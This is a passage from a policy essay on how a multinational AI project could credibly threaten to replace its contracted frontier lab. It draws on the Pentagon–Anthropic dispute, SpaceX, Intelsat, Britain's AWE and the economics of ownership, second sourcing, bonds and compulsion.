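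Critics thought the majority had read the law too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress's words describe a different kind of threat. Seventeen former officials from both parties warned in a legal brief that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

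On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court hadn't answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Those cases are suggestive, but three is a small number to predict from.

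Until that changes, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but the wider ban that Trump and Hegseth announced has no effect. Neither ruling would force a government to keep buying from a lab it no longer wants. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor. The legal uncertainty is about penalties beyond the lost business, and only those penalties could have cost Anthropic much.

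### How long it took to replace Claude

Civilian agencies quickly stopped using Anthropic's models. The agency that runs USAi, the government's shared AI service, suspended them on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. These offices mostly used Claude as a general assistant, so another assistant could do much the same job.

The classified systems were harder to switch because contractors had built other software around Claude. One source told Reuters that Palantir had to put another model into Maven and rebuild parts of its own product (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). Palantir's Maven-related contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion. Some military users put off the change because they expected the two sides to settle, and Michael's email of 4 March suggests that their expectation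 had some basis. Lin's March ruling may have given them another reason to wait, although it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. In early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude. The change took about seven months, one more than Trump had allowed. OpenAI had announced an agreement within hours, so most of the delay came from approving the new models and fitting them into existing systems.

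There are conflicting accounts of Maven's move away from Claude. Michael said in September that all of Palantir's work had moved "months ago". Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change hadn't hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). But sources in a BBC report of 5 October contradicted the official account of Maven. Michael had ordered the move and Sankar's company had carried it out, so both had reason to describe it as complete and painless. The seven months are better evidence about classified work in general than about Maven, where replacing Claude was probably hardest.

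It is also unclear whether the military's AI got better or worse. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features in GenAI.mil, which couldn't run agents or connect to an email inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

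Although a rival's product could replace Claude for existing tasks, parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newest model. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, which it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Judge Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. If those reports are right, one part of the Pentagon was adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was removing another.

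Michael concluded that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. The Pentagon now uses several. He didn't say what the move cost, and contractors had to do much of the work. Their trade associations told the court about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and products that companies had to redesign.

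### A product, not a laboratory

The Pentagon was replacing a finished product, and OpenAI, Google and xAI had already trained alternatives, mainly for other customers and at their own expense. The Pentagon had to approve and install these models, but it didn't have to wait for them to be developed. A joint project would be replacing the lab that was developing the project's frontier models, perhaps halfway through a training run. The new lab would have to learn why the old one had made its choices, then do better than either had done before. The Pentagon case doesn't show how long that would take.

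The Pentagon also kept its old supplier's product while it looked for a new one. A model already running on military systems doesn't change, and Anthropic couldn't switch it off, so the Pentagon avoided a gap like the one in the worked example. A project that owned its current model could likewise keep using it after dismissing the lab, but research on the next one might stop immediately.

Anthropic also made the change easier by offering to help with the handover. Its dispute was over principles rather than money, and a lab that wanted a higher price would have had more reason to make the transition difficult. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic wasn't helpful during the phase-out, which an international body could not do. The president could also decide alone, whereas a project's member states would have to agree on a successor.

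Despite these differences, the case shows that a government may carry out a threat to drop a supplier even when doing so looks likely to hurt it, especially if it can buy something similar from a competitor. In February, Anthropic's managers could reasonably have doubted that the Pentagon would give up the only frontier model on its classified cloud. The Pentagon did so anyway, and by the official account it was coping without the model by autumn.

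### SpaceX and a threat that nobody carried out

Eight months earlier, the same administration had threatened another supplier and found that it couldn't follow through. Trump fell out with Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, in the spring of 2025, partly over a budget bill. On 5 June, Trump suggested on social media that he could terminate the government's contracts with Musk's companies, according to Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs*. SpaceX's contracts were worth about $22 billion, according to Reuters' *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*.

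Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft "immediately" (quoted in Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Amid Trump-Musk Fight, Warren Presses Rubio on National Security Contingency Plans*, 2025). Dragon was then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk soon withdrew the threat (The War Zone, 2025). It was hard to believe from the start, because SpaceX would have lost a major customer and probably faced legal action.

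Four days after making its threat, the White House was still working out its outside option, meaning what it could do without SpaceX. On 9 June an official at the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies to fill in a scorecard on the company. Each agency had to list the value of its SpaceX contracts and say whether any competitor could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025).

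The U.S. government had few alternatives to SpaceX. Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that officials concluded they couldn't eliminate most of the contracts because the Pentagon and NASA needed them. Only a few contracts could face further scrutiny, according to The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can't Quit Elon Musk's SpaceX*. These accounts all rely on the Journal's unnamed sources, but the state of the launch market makes them plausible.

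SpaceX's obvious rival, United Launch Alliance, was the Pentagon's second supplier, but it wasn't ready. Its new rocket, Vulcan, had been late to win the military's approval. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Space Force had therefore moved two GPS satellites from Vulcan to SpaceX's Falcon 9, and launched the second on 30 May after only three months of preparation. That was less than a week before Trump's threat.

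SpaceX owns the rockets and spacecraft and employs the people who fly them. A new agreement with OpenAI gave the Pentagon a trained model to test, but an agreement with another rocket company wouldn't have produced a certified rocket. This seems the best explanation for why the administration acted against its AI supplier and not against SpaceX. Politics may also have played a part, since Trump and Musk had been close allies and could expect to be again.

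Officials could still limit SpaceX's future contracts. Futurism reported that they looked for other companies to work on Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system for which SpaceX had been the favorite. Withholding a new contract was easier than cancelling an old one because nobody yet depended on the new work.

In 2026, the Pentagon replaced Claude with other models to reduce its dependence on Anthropic, but one of them was Grok, from xAI. By then xAI was part of SpaceX, whose contracts officials had found too important to cancel.

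### How Intelsat phased out its manager

MacAskill models his plan for an AI project on Intelsat, which also began with an American company in charge. Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) in 1962 as a federally regulated private company. The countries that founded Intelsat in 1964 owned the satellites jointly but hired Comsat to manage the system. Comsat also represented the United States in Intelsat and held about 61% of the investment.

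Votes depended on investment, so the other members couldn't dismiss Comsat as manager without its consent. They could hardly have run the system themselves, since Comsat employed most of the people in the organisation who knew how. Their main opportunity came from the founding agreements, which were interim and called for negotiations on permanent ones. The interim terms stayed in force until the permanent ones were ready, so a deadlock would have left Comsat as manager.

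The negotiations opened in Washington in February 1969 and lasted more than two years. European governments in particular wanted an international staff to manage the satellites, while the United States wanted to keep Comsat. The compromise, which took effect in February 1973, had several stages:

1. Comsat would go on managing the system for six years, now under a contract with a fixed end.
2. A secretary general would take over administrative work such as finance.
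3. By the end of 1976, a director general would replace the secretary general and supervise Comsat.
4. When Comsat's contract ended in February 1979, the director general would take full responsibility for management.

The new agreement also capped any member's voting share on the board at 40%, so the United States could no longer win a vote alone. Comsat left the manager's role on schedule but remained the largest investor and kept selling technical services to Intelsat. This gave Comsat a reason to cooperate and let Intelsat keep using Comsat's engineers.

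The other members succeeded, but ten years passed between the opening of the talks and the end of Comsat's contract. The case is closer to a planned replacement than to a termination, because Comsat wasn't facing dismissal at short notice for bad behavior. It shows that members can remove a dominant country's company from management if they are willing to wait and the company keeps something of value afterwards.

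An AI project might not be able to wait six years, which would cover many generations of AI models. Communications satellites stayed useful for years, and telephone customers didn't care who managed them. Intelsat also bought its satellites from other companies, so it could replace Comsat without replacing the designers and builders of its most advanced equipment.

### Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory

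Britain changed managers much faster at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs, builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The state owns AWE's main sites, at Aldermaston and Burghfield, but a succession of private contractors ran them for almost three decades under an arrangement much like the one at Lawrence Livermore.

The first was a consortium called Hunting-BRAE, which took over in 1993. It lost the work in a new competition, and another consortium replaced it in April 2000. By 2020 Lockheed Martin held 51% of this second consortium, and the service companies Serco and Jacobs held 24.5% each. The consortium's contract was due to run until 2025.

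In November 2020 the Ministry of Defence announced that it would end the contract early and take over AWE itself, which it did on 1 July 2021. The ministry said direct ownership would simplify its relationship with AWE and give it more flexibility in managing the nuclear deterrent. It didn't cite a breach of contract by the consortium as a reason.

The ministry had reasons to be dissatisfied, though. In January 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, had reported that a new warhead assembly building at Burghfield was more than six years late and that its expected cost had risen from £734 million to about £1.8 billion. The auditors blamed much of this on the ministry, which had let construction begin before the design was mature and had signed contracts that left most of the financial risk with the taxpayer. Removing the consortium therefore couldn't fix everything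 that had gone wrong.

The consortium had little power to resist because it owned almost nothing that AWE needed. The state owned the land and buildings. The thousands of scientists and engineers worked for a separate company, AWE plc, and the consortium held that company's shares only while it had the contract. When the contract ended on 30 June, the shares passed to the ministry, and the staff kept the same employer and workplace.

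That arrangement avoids the problem of staff loyalty that Williamson raised. If Lockheed Martin had employed the scientists directly, the ministry would have owned two nuclear sites and had to persuade people to work there. The ministry also didn't need a rival bidder, because the organisation that would do the work afterwards was already doing it.

AWE is the only employer in Britain for people who design nuclear warheads. Researchers at a frontier AI lab can choose among several employers, so the same legal structure wouldn't keep an AI team together as well. The consortium also hadn't created AWE's expertise, which the state had built up long before it brought in contractors.

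### The four cases compared

Cases like these probably make leaving a supplier look easier than it is, because buyers that depend completely on one may never threaten to leave and so don't appear in the record. Four cases are also too few to separate the influence of ownership from that of politics or personalities. Still, the administration backed away in the one case where neither a competitor nor the buyer's own organisation could take over the work.

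| | Pentagon and Anthropic | US government and SpaceX | Intelsat and Comsat | Britain and AWE's contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the main assets? | Anthropic owned the model; the Pentagon and its contractors ran copies of it | SpaceX | Intelsat's members owned the satellites; Comsat employed the staff | The state owned the sites; AWE plc employed the staff |
| Was a replacement ready? | Rival models existed but needed approval and installation | For most contracts, no | No; Intelsat built up its own management | Yes, AWE itself |
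| How long did the change take? | About 7 months | It didn't happen | 6 years under the final contract, 10 from the first talks | 8 months |
| What did it cost the buyer? | Rebuilt software and long lawsuits; total unknown | Little, because it cancelled little or nothing | Years more under Comsat's management | Direct responsibility for the sites and their overruns |
| Who gave way? | Neither side on the disputed terms | Both withdrew or dropped their threats | Both: Comsat gave up management, the others accepted a long delay | The contractor |

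## What would make the threat more believable, and at what cost?

Britain's defence ministry could remove its nuclear contractor in eight months because the state already owned the sites and a separate company employed the staff. A project that hired a private lab would have to acquire such advantages, and each has drawbacks. The available remedies change what the project would lose by replacing the lab, what the lab would lose by being replaced, or both.

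### Owning what the lab works with

The project could own the data centres, the model weights or the training code. Ownership would give it what Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call a residual right of control, meaning the right to decide anything about an asset that the contract hasn't settled. In their example, a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer and then wants another print run. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so the owner of the press decides whether it goes ahead.

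In the model, two managers sign a contract, and each then invests effort or money that no court could measure. Later they find out what needs doing and bargain over it. They always reach an efficient agreement, but an owner gets a better deal because the owner can refuse to let the other side use the asset. Both managers foresee this when deciding how much to invest. A manager who owns everything tends to invest too much and the other too little, whereas both invest moderately if each owns a part.

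Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce ownership to the right to exclude other people from an asset. They give the example of a yacht with a chef, a skipper and one very important customer, a tycoon. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else. Nobody can write a contract about this in advance, so the chef will later have to share the 240 equally with everyone whose agreement is necessary:

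- If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon. The chef would get 240 / 3 = 80, which is less than 100, and doesn't learn the cuisine.
- If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace and the chef needs only the tycoon. The chef gets 240 / 2 = 120 and learns it.

The chef would also learn the cuisine if the chef owned the yacht. But suppose the skipper could add another 240 by spending 100 on studying the local islands. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would need agreements with both the chef and the tycoon and would get only 80, so the skipper wouldn't study the islands. The chef and the skipper both make the effort only if the tycoon owns the yacht.

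The project could buy its own computing cluster. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, so this would mostly remove the cloud company that owns the computers from the bargaining. The lab would become easier to replace, and with one fewer party to bargain with, it might also have more reason to invest. The project would have to pay for the cluster and wait a year or more to obtain chips and power.

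It is riskier for the project to own the weights and the training code, because the lab's own work creates them. If the project could hand both to a competitor, the lab might keep its best methods for its commercial models and give the project ones that are several months older, which officials would have trouble detecting. Hart and Moore also conclude that a person who is indispensable to an asset should own it. If only a few researchers could improve the project's model, taking it from them would weaken their incentive to do so and give the project little it could use without them.

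Short of slavery, as Hart and Moore put it, a boss has no direct control over what workers know. Owning an asset that workers need does give indirect control, because they have a reason to please whoever decides who may use it. Researchers who wanted to work on the very large training runs in MacAskill's plan would have to stay on good terms with the project, even if the lab employed them. A cluster no better than those at rival companies wouldn't have this effect.

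How much ownership affects investment is less certain. Grossman and Hart looked at American insurance, where some agents own their client lists and can take those clients to another insurer. These agents brought in about 65% of premiums for property and casualty insurance, where renewals depend heavily on the agent's service, but only about 12% for life insurance, where customers seldom switch. That fits the theory, though the two businesses differ in other ways. Antràs, in *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, reviews later research on international trade and finds it suggestive.

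The prediction also depends on how people bargain. *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?* (de Meza and Lockwood, 1998) assumes that taking another job ends the talks, as under the outside option principle. A manager whose investment matters a great deal should then sometimes not own the assets, which would weaken the case against public ownership of the weights. But *Spillovers, investment incentives and the property rights theory of the firm* (de Meza and Lockwood, 2004) finds that ownership needn't demotivate owners who can still use part of what the other side built after the two separate. A project that kept the weights would be in that position, so it shouldn't assume that the lab would go on investing as before.

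Public ownership can also let member states hold each other up. Hart and Moore show that assets which are useless apart should have a single owner. If the chef owned the yacht's galley and the skipper owned its hull, anyone who wanted to use the yacht would need to satisfy both. Dividing the encrypted weights among the founding members has the same drawback. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret into *n* parts so that any *t* of them can restore it. The plan has nine founders. If restoring the weights took all nine parts, any one state could block a transfer to a new lab. If it took six, blocking a transfer would take four states, but a thief would need only six parts.

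### Paying a second lab

A second lab already working for the project would shorten the gap after a termination and also give the project better information. If the incumbent said a safety test would delay training by four months, the project could ask the second lab's staff, who train similar models, whether that was plausible.

The financial saving doesn't justify a large second contract. In the worked example, the second lab reduced the incumbent's maximum demand from 6.75 to 3. That saves the project at most 3.75, or one eighth of the 30 it pays over five years. A second lab would have to cost less than that or be useful for something besides bargaining. It would be easier to justify if the main danger were the incumbent refusing an important safety test, since the harm could be much larger than any price increase.

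The second lab would also need chips. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) predicts that pooling all Western computing power would speed up development, though bureaucracy and reduced innovation might cancel this out. Splitting the project's own computing power would slow development. If the second lab received a quarter of the chips, the incumbent's largest training run would take about a third longer. The labs would also duplicate much of their work, because each would have to learn from its own failed experiments unless the project made them share results. Sharing results would make the second lab a better replacement, but it would also make the two labs more likely to make the same mistakes.

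More labs also mean more places where secrets can leak. If each lab had an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen each year, a project with two labs would have a 19% chance of at least one theft. That probably overstates the risk added by a second lab. As Forethought points out, some of the risk grows with the number of people and buildings, so splitting the same staff between two labs adds less risk than doubling the staff would. A single large project might also attract more serious attacks. But if both labs held the same model, a thief would only need to breach the less secure one.

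Two labs might cut corners to get ahead of each other, or compete to look safer, and Forethought doesn't know which effect would be stronger. It tentatively concludes that putting all Western development into one project would be harmful on balance, because that would concentrate power and leave fewer independent experts able to expose wrongdoing. This argument concerns the whole industry rather than two contractors who answer to the same officials, but a second lab could still bring in some of those independent experts.

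The project could save money by having the second lab practise instead of running a full programme. The lab might receive the incumbent's code every few months and try to repeat a small training run with it. This would test whether outsiders could use the code and its documentation, but not whether the lab could manage a run a thousand times larger. Under the outside option principle, a half-prepared successor may not improve the project's terms.

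Unlike the Pentagon, which now uses several ready-made models, a project that wanted a second lab to train a frontier model to its specifications would have to pay for much of the development itself.

### Tilting the next competition

A project that expects to recompete the work could favor the challenger, or it could favor the incumbent to give it more reason to invest. In *Repeated Auctions of Incentive Contracts, Investment and Bidding Parity*, Laffont and Tirole (1987) worked out when a buyer should do each. They call a switch to a new supplier "second sourcing", though the buyer in their model never employs two suppliers at once.

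The model has two periods. The buyer hires one company in the first and can replace it in the second. In the version where the incumbent invests money, the costs are:

- Incumbent in the first period: C₁ = β − e₁ + i²/2
- Incumbent in the second period: C₂ = β − e₂ − αi
- Challenger in the second period: C′ = β′ − e′ − kαi

β and β′ are the companies' basic costs, so a lower number means a more efficient company. The letter e stands for effort, which cuts costs in the same period. The incumbent invests i, which costs i²/2 at once and saves αi later. A successor inherits the share k of that saving, the transferable part. The rest, 1 − k, is specific to the incumbent. In AI, well-documented training code would be mostly transferable, while familiarity between the lab's staff and the project's inspectors would be specific.

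Suppose the incumbent's basic cost is 100 and its investment will save 20, of which 15 would transfer to a challenger. Leaving effort aside, the incumbent's cost in the second period is 80, and a challenger with a basic cost of 95 would match it. A buyer that treated the two equally would therefore replace the incumbent whenever the challenger's basic cost was below 95. A cutoff of 92 would favor the incumbent, and a cutoff of 98 would favor the challenger.

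The buyer sees each company's total cost but not its efficiency or effort, and may not see the investment either. Laffont and Tirole find three reasons for the buyer to treat the companies unequally.

If the incumbent loses the contract, a competitor gets the benefit of its transferable investments. Suppose a lab could spend 10 on documenting its training code, which would save 20 for whoever held the next contract. If the lab had a 60% chance of being replaced, its expected benefit would be 0.4 × 20 = 8, and it wouldn't do it. If the project lowered that chance to 40%, the expected benefit would be 12, and the lab would do it. This gives the project a reason to favor the incumbent when it awards the next contract.

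Specific investment has the opposite effect. It gives the incumbent an advantage, so only a challenger with a low basic cost can win. In the example, under equal treatment, a challenger needs a basic cost below 95 to win, while the incumbent can win with a higher one. The buyer therefore knows more about a winning challenger and can leave it with less profit. An incumbent that knows it has a lead can also keep more of the gain. Favoring the challenger reduces what the buyer pays on average, even though it sometimes means choosing the company with higher costs.

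A third effect favors the incumbent when it learns from practice instead of by spending money. An efficient company can pretend to be inefficient by putting in less effort, so that its costs match those of an inefficient company. But it then also learns less, which hurts it in the second period if it still has the contract. The more likely it is to keep the contract, the more it can expect to lose by pretending.

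| What the incumbent invests | Can the buyer measure it? | Whom the buyer should favor |
|---|---|---|
| Money, fully transferable | Yes | Neither |
| Money, fully transferable | No | Incumbent |
| Money, fully specific | Yes or no | Challenger |
| Practice, fully transferable | No | Incumbent |
| Practice, partly specific | No | Either, depending on which effect is stronger |

A project can count chips and buildings, so it could pay for the right amount and treat both labs equally. The quality of code or documentation is much harder to measure, so there the project would have reason to favor the incumbent. It can also encourage investment through how it pays. When the incumbent invests money that the buyer can't measure, Laffont and Tirole recommend reimbursing more of the incumbent's costs in the first period and moving closer to a fixed price in the second.

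The published paper, *Repeated auctions of incentive contracts, investment, and bidding parity* (1988), describes the gains from second sourcing as "not so large as one might hope". This doubt about switching suppliers follows from the second row of the table. A buyer gains most from a switch when the incumbent's investments are transferable, because the successor can use them, but that is also when the buyer should favor the incumbent. In a simplified version of the model, the buyer should favor an inefficient incumbent most, because an inefficient company expects to lose the contract and so has the least reason to invest.

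This is a problem for an AI project because the measures that make a lab replaceable, such as requiring it to hand over its code and data, work by making its investments transferable. But the problem may be smaller for a frontier lab than for a water company, because the lab would keep improving its training methods for commercial customers even if it expected to lose the public contract. It would be most likely to neglect work that only the project wanted, such as documentation for a successor or tests of unusual dangers.

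The model also assumes that the buyer can bind itself in advance to a rule for replacing the incumbent, and that nobody renegotiates afterwards. This leaves out the main difficulty, because a project that could commit itself in this way would already have a credible threat. The results are therefore more useful for choosing a rule than for judging whether the states would follow it.

### Prices and penalties agreed in advance

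If the lab owned the cluster, the project could secure the right to buy it on a fixed price schedule. That would avoid most of the dispute over what the used equipment is worth, and the project would know the cost of replacement before making a threat. But the scheduled price would often differ from the market value. Suppose a cluster costs $10 billion and the scheduled price falls by $2 billion a year, to $6 billion after two years. If a chip shortage had raised the cluster's market value to $9 billion by then, the lab would lose $3 billion on the sale and would have reason to delay it. If the market value had fallen to $3 billion, the project would do better to buy other machines.

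A right to buy is valuable because the project would use it only when the price was favorable, so the lab would charge for it in the original contract. If the lab rented the cluster, the project would also need the owner's agreement, preferably before the lab started using it.

A bond works more directly. The lab deposits money at the start and forfeits it if the project terminates the contract for a serious breach. In the worked example, termination would cost the project 11 and the lab 1, and an equal split of the gains from continuing would transfer 5 to the lab. The table shows how different payments of 4 on termination would change these amounts.

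| Payment on termination | Most the lab can demand | Lab's loss from termination | Amount moved to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Lab forfeits 4 to the project | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Lab forfeits 4 to someone else | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Project pays the lab 4 | 15 | −3 (a gain) | 9 |

A bond payable to the project makes the threat both more credible and more effective. If the money went to a charity or another state's treasury, the lab would fear termination more, but the project would be no more willing to terminate. A bond of more than 5 payable to the project would also make the threat credible in the earlier dispute over a safety test worth 6.

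A bond above 11 would be too large, because the project would make money by dismissing a lab that had done nothing wrong. A sensible lab would demand an independent panel to decide whether there had been a breach, and would raise its price to cover the risk that the panel made a mistake. Smaller labs might not be able to afford the bond, which would leave fewer bidders. The states could also waive the bond in a settlement, as Oakland waived most of its fines for delay.

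A project would also do better to tie the bond to something it could check at the handover, such as whether an independent team could repeat a training run from the lab's code and records, than to the next contractor's costs. Laffont and Tirole considered making a displaced company's payment depend on its successor's costs, which would discourage the company from leaving problems that raised them. They rejected this partly because the buyer and the successor would both have an incentive to manipulate the accounts so that the old company had to pay. The penalty might also fall due five or ten years after the company had left.

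Promising the lab compensation is risky, as the last row of the table shows. It makes termination more expensive for the project and less harmful to the lab, and a fee of more than 1 would leave the lab better off if the project terminated the contract. Yet Laffont and Tirole find that, in a simplified case with fully transferable investment, the buyer can get the right company to win the second competition by promising the incumbent a cancellation fee in the first. (The 1987 version is inconsistent about whether the fee rises or falls with the incumbent's efficiency, but its formula gives a more efficient incumbent a larger fee.) A project could limit the damage by paying the fee only if it changed labs for its own convenience, and not if the lab breached the contract.

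Threats of smaller sanctions, such as withholding a payment, are easier to believe. But in the example the lab gains only 1 from keeping the contract, so it might leave or slow its work if the sanctions added up to more than that. To impose larger sanctions, a project would first have to pay the lab more than it could earn elsewhere.

Taking away part of the work could be more effective because it would also build up a second lab. Hart and Moore argue that an owner's main advantage over a customer is being able to dismiss one worker, while a customer can usually only stop dealing with the whole company. Dividing the contract into separate tasks would give the project some of that advantage. The project could move security testing to another lab after a first failure and the operation of the finished model after a second, and each move would make the next threat more believable.

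The most important tasks are hard to split between contractors. The researchers who design a training run need to know what went wrong in the previous one, and a lab that had lost the testing work might be slow to share that information. The contract would have to require the lab to give other contractors access from the beginning, because the lab would have little reason to agree later.

### Compulsion by the host state

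A government whose threat to terminate is weak can also compel the lab to cooperate. Under compulsory purchase, the state takes an asset and pays compensation, which a court can set if the parties disagree. The owner can dispute the price but can't hold out for a better one by refusing to sell. This would suit data centres and perhaps model weights. It would work badly for a whole lab, because the compensation could be enormous and the researchers could still resign.

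Emergency production powers are more flexible. When Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, examined what the Act would allow. The government can:

- require a company to fill defence orders before all others
- require it to accept and perform a contract
- allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions that the president sets
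- require information, as the Biden administration did when it made AI companies report on training and safety tests.

Officials use the first power routinely, including for software. The powers to force a contract on a company and to allocate services are much less tested. Rozenshtein thinks the main legal question would be whether the government was asking for an existing product. An order to supply Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions could arguably count as the same product on different terms. An order to retrain Claude without its safety guardrails would look more like a demand for a new product, and might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

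By the same reasoning, a government could probably order a dismissed lab to keep running the project's existing model while a successor prepared. That would remove much of the gap that makes replacement expensive, and it would stop the lab from threatening an immediate shutdown. An order to train the next model, or to teach a competitor how to train it, would be harder to defend in court and hard to enforce, since officials couldn't easily tell whether the lab was doing its best.

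The power can influence a company even if the government never uses it. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein quotes, says that potential authority is sometimes enough to get a result through consultation. It wasn't enough in Anthropic's case, and Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped this threat and turned to the supply chain designation instead.

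Coercion also carries political risks. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Defense Production Act as a weapon against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains more broadly that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilization into a general tool of economic intervention. If the government used the Act against one lab, others might be less willing to bid.

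These powers also depend on the legislature. When Hegseth made the threat, the Act was due to run until September 2026. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described money still going to a gas pipeline, but that doesn't establish that the powers to compel companies were still in force. A project that relied on them throughout a long contract would need one country's legislature to keep renewing them.

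A joint project would have no such powers. It would have to ask the lab's home state to act, and that state could refuse or ask for something in return, such as earlier access to new models, lighter safety rules for its own companies, or a promise that another of its companies would replace the lab. The other members would then depend less on the lab but more on its government.

The United States would be in an especially strong position under MacAskill's plan because it would have a majority of the votes and host half the computing power. Enforcing the project's agreements would be a major decision, so the United States could block it. Forethought's summary of the plan, but not the draft treaty, also requires the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Four other founders could then block enforcement too. That veto would protect them from a decision they disliked, but it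 wouldn't help them get American courts or officials to act.

The host could also use its powers against the project. If the American president decided that another contract was necessary for national defence, the lab would have to fill that contract first. The lab's managers could then truthfully tell the project that its work was late because their own government's contract had taken priority.

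The other founders would have some protection. They would hold half of the computing power, parts of the encrypted weights and kill switches for all the data centres. Some could threaten to withhold equipment that the United States needs for making chips. But carrying out most of these threats would hurt the states that made them. Switching off every data centre would stop the whole project, so the United States might doubt that Canada or Japan would do it over a delayed safety test. The plan mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own. This threat would be easier to believe and do less damage, but it would put less pressure on the host.

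If the project could choose a successor in another member state, no single government could protect the incumbent. This would require a capable lab outside the United States. The members could pay to develop one, but like any second lab, it would split computing power and add security risks.

### Would audits be enough?

Because making the threat more believable has so many drawbacks, the states might decide to tolerate a weak threat and govern the lab by other means. They could inspect its work, pay it in stages as it met agreed goals, and give it a share in the project's success. Grossman and Hart lend some support to this approach. They assume that any audit an owner can carry out on a subsidiary could also be arranged with an independent company. If that is right, the project wouldn't need to own the lab to find out what it was doing.

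The contract also wouldn't have to anticipate every dispute. Crocker and Masten describe relational contracts, in which the parties agree on a process for setting future terms. A standing technical panel could decide whether a test was worth a month's delay. Williamson sees such arrangements as a way to limit conflict so that both sides can realize the gains from working together. A lab that felt secure would also have more reason to invest in things that a successor could use, for the reasons Laffont and Tirole give. Most American cable operators seem to have kept their promises reasonably well even though cities hardly ever replaced them.

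But an audit only tells the project about a problem. The audits of TransDigm didn't give officials another place to buy a part they urgently needed. If an AI inspector found that the lab had skipped a test, the project would still have to withhold a payment, take work away or end the contract. The lab would compare that penalty with the cost of running the test.

The project and the lab may end up bargaining over the right to inspect. Grossman and Hart acknowledge that a right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, which belongs to whoever owns the asset. Suppose the contract gives inspectors access to the training logs, and the lab later starts using AI agents that keep their working notes somewhere else. If the lab controls the servers, it can decide whether the inspectors see those notes. A project that owned the servers could read the notes itself, provided it employed people who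 understood them.

A share in the profits would help with some disputes by giving the lab a reason to control costs and finish on time, but it would make disputes over safety worse. If the lab had a 5% share and the delay from a safety test would lose the project $1 billion of profit to a competitor, the lab would lose $50 million by agreeing to the test. The states could base the lab's reward on safety instead of profit, but they would then need a measure of safety that the lab couldn't satisfy just by preparing for the test. MacAskill's plan would let companies buy non-voting shares in the profits. This would keep them out of the project's decisions, but they would still gain just as much from an early release.

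Audits and staged payments are probably adequate for disputes over schedules, prices and minor tests, where the project can withhold more than the lab would save by refusing. They are much weaker when the lab has a strong reason to refuse, for example because a test might show that it should retrain a model or postpone its release by a year. No fee cut in an ordinary contract would outweigh the cost of retraining or delay. The project would then have to replace the lab, persuade the host state to intervene, or accept the lab's decision.
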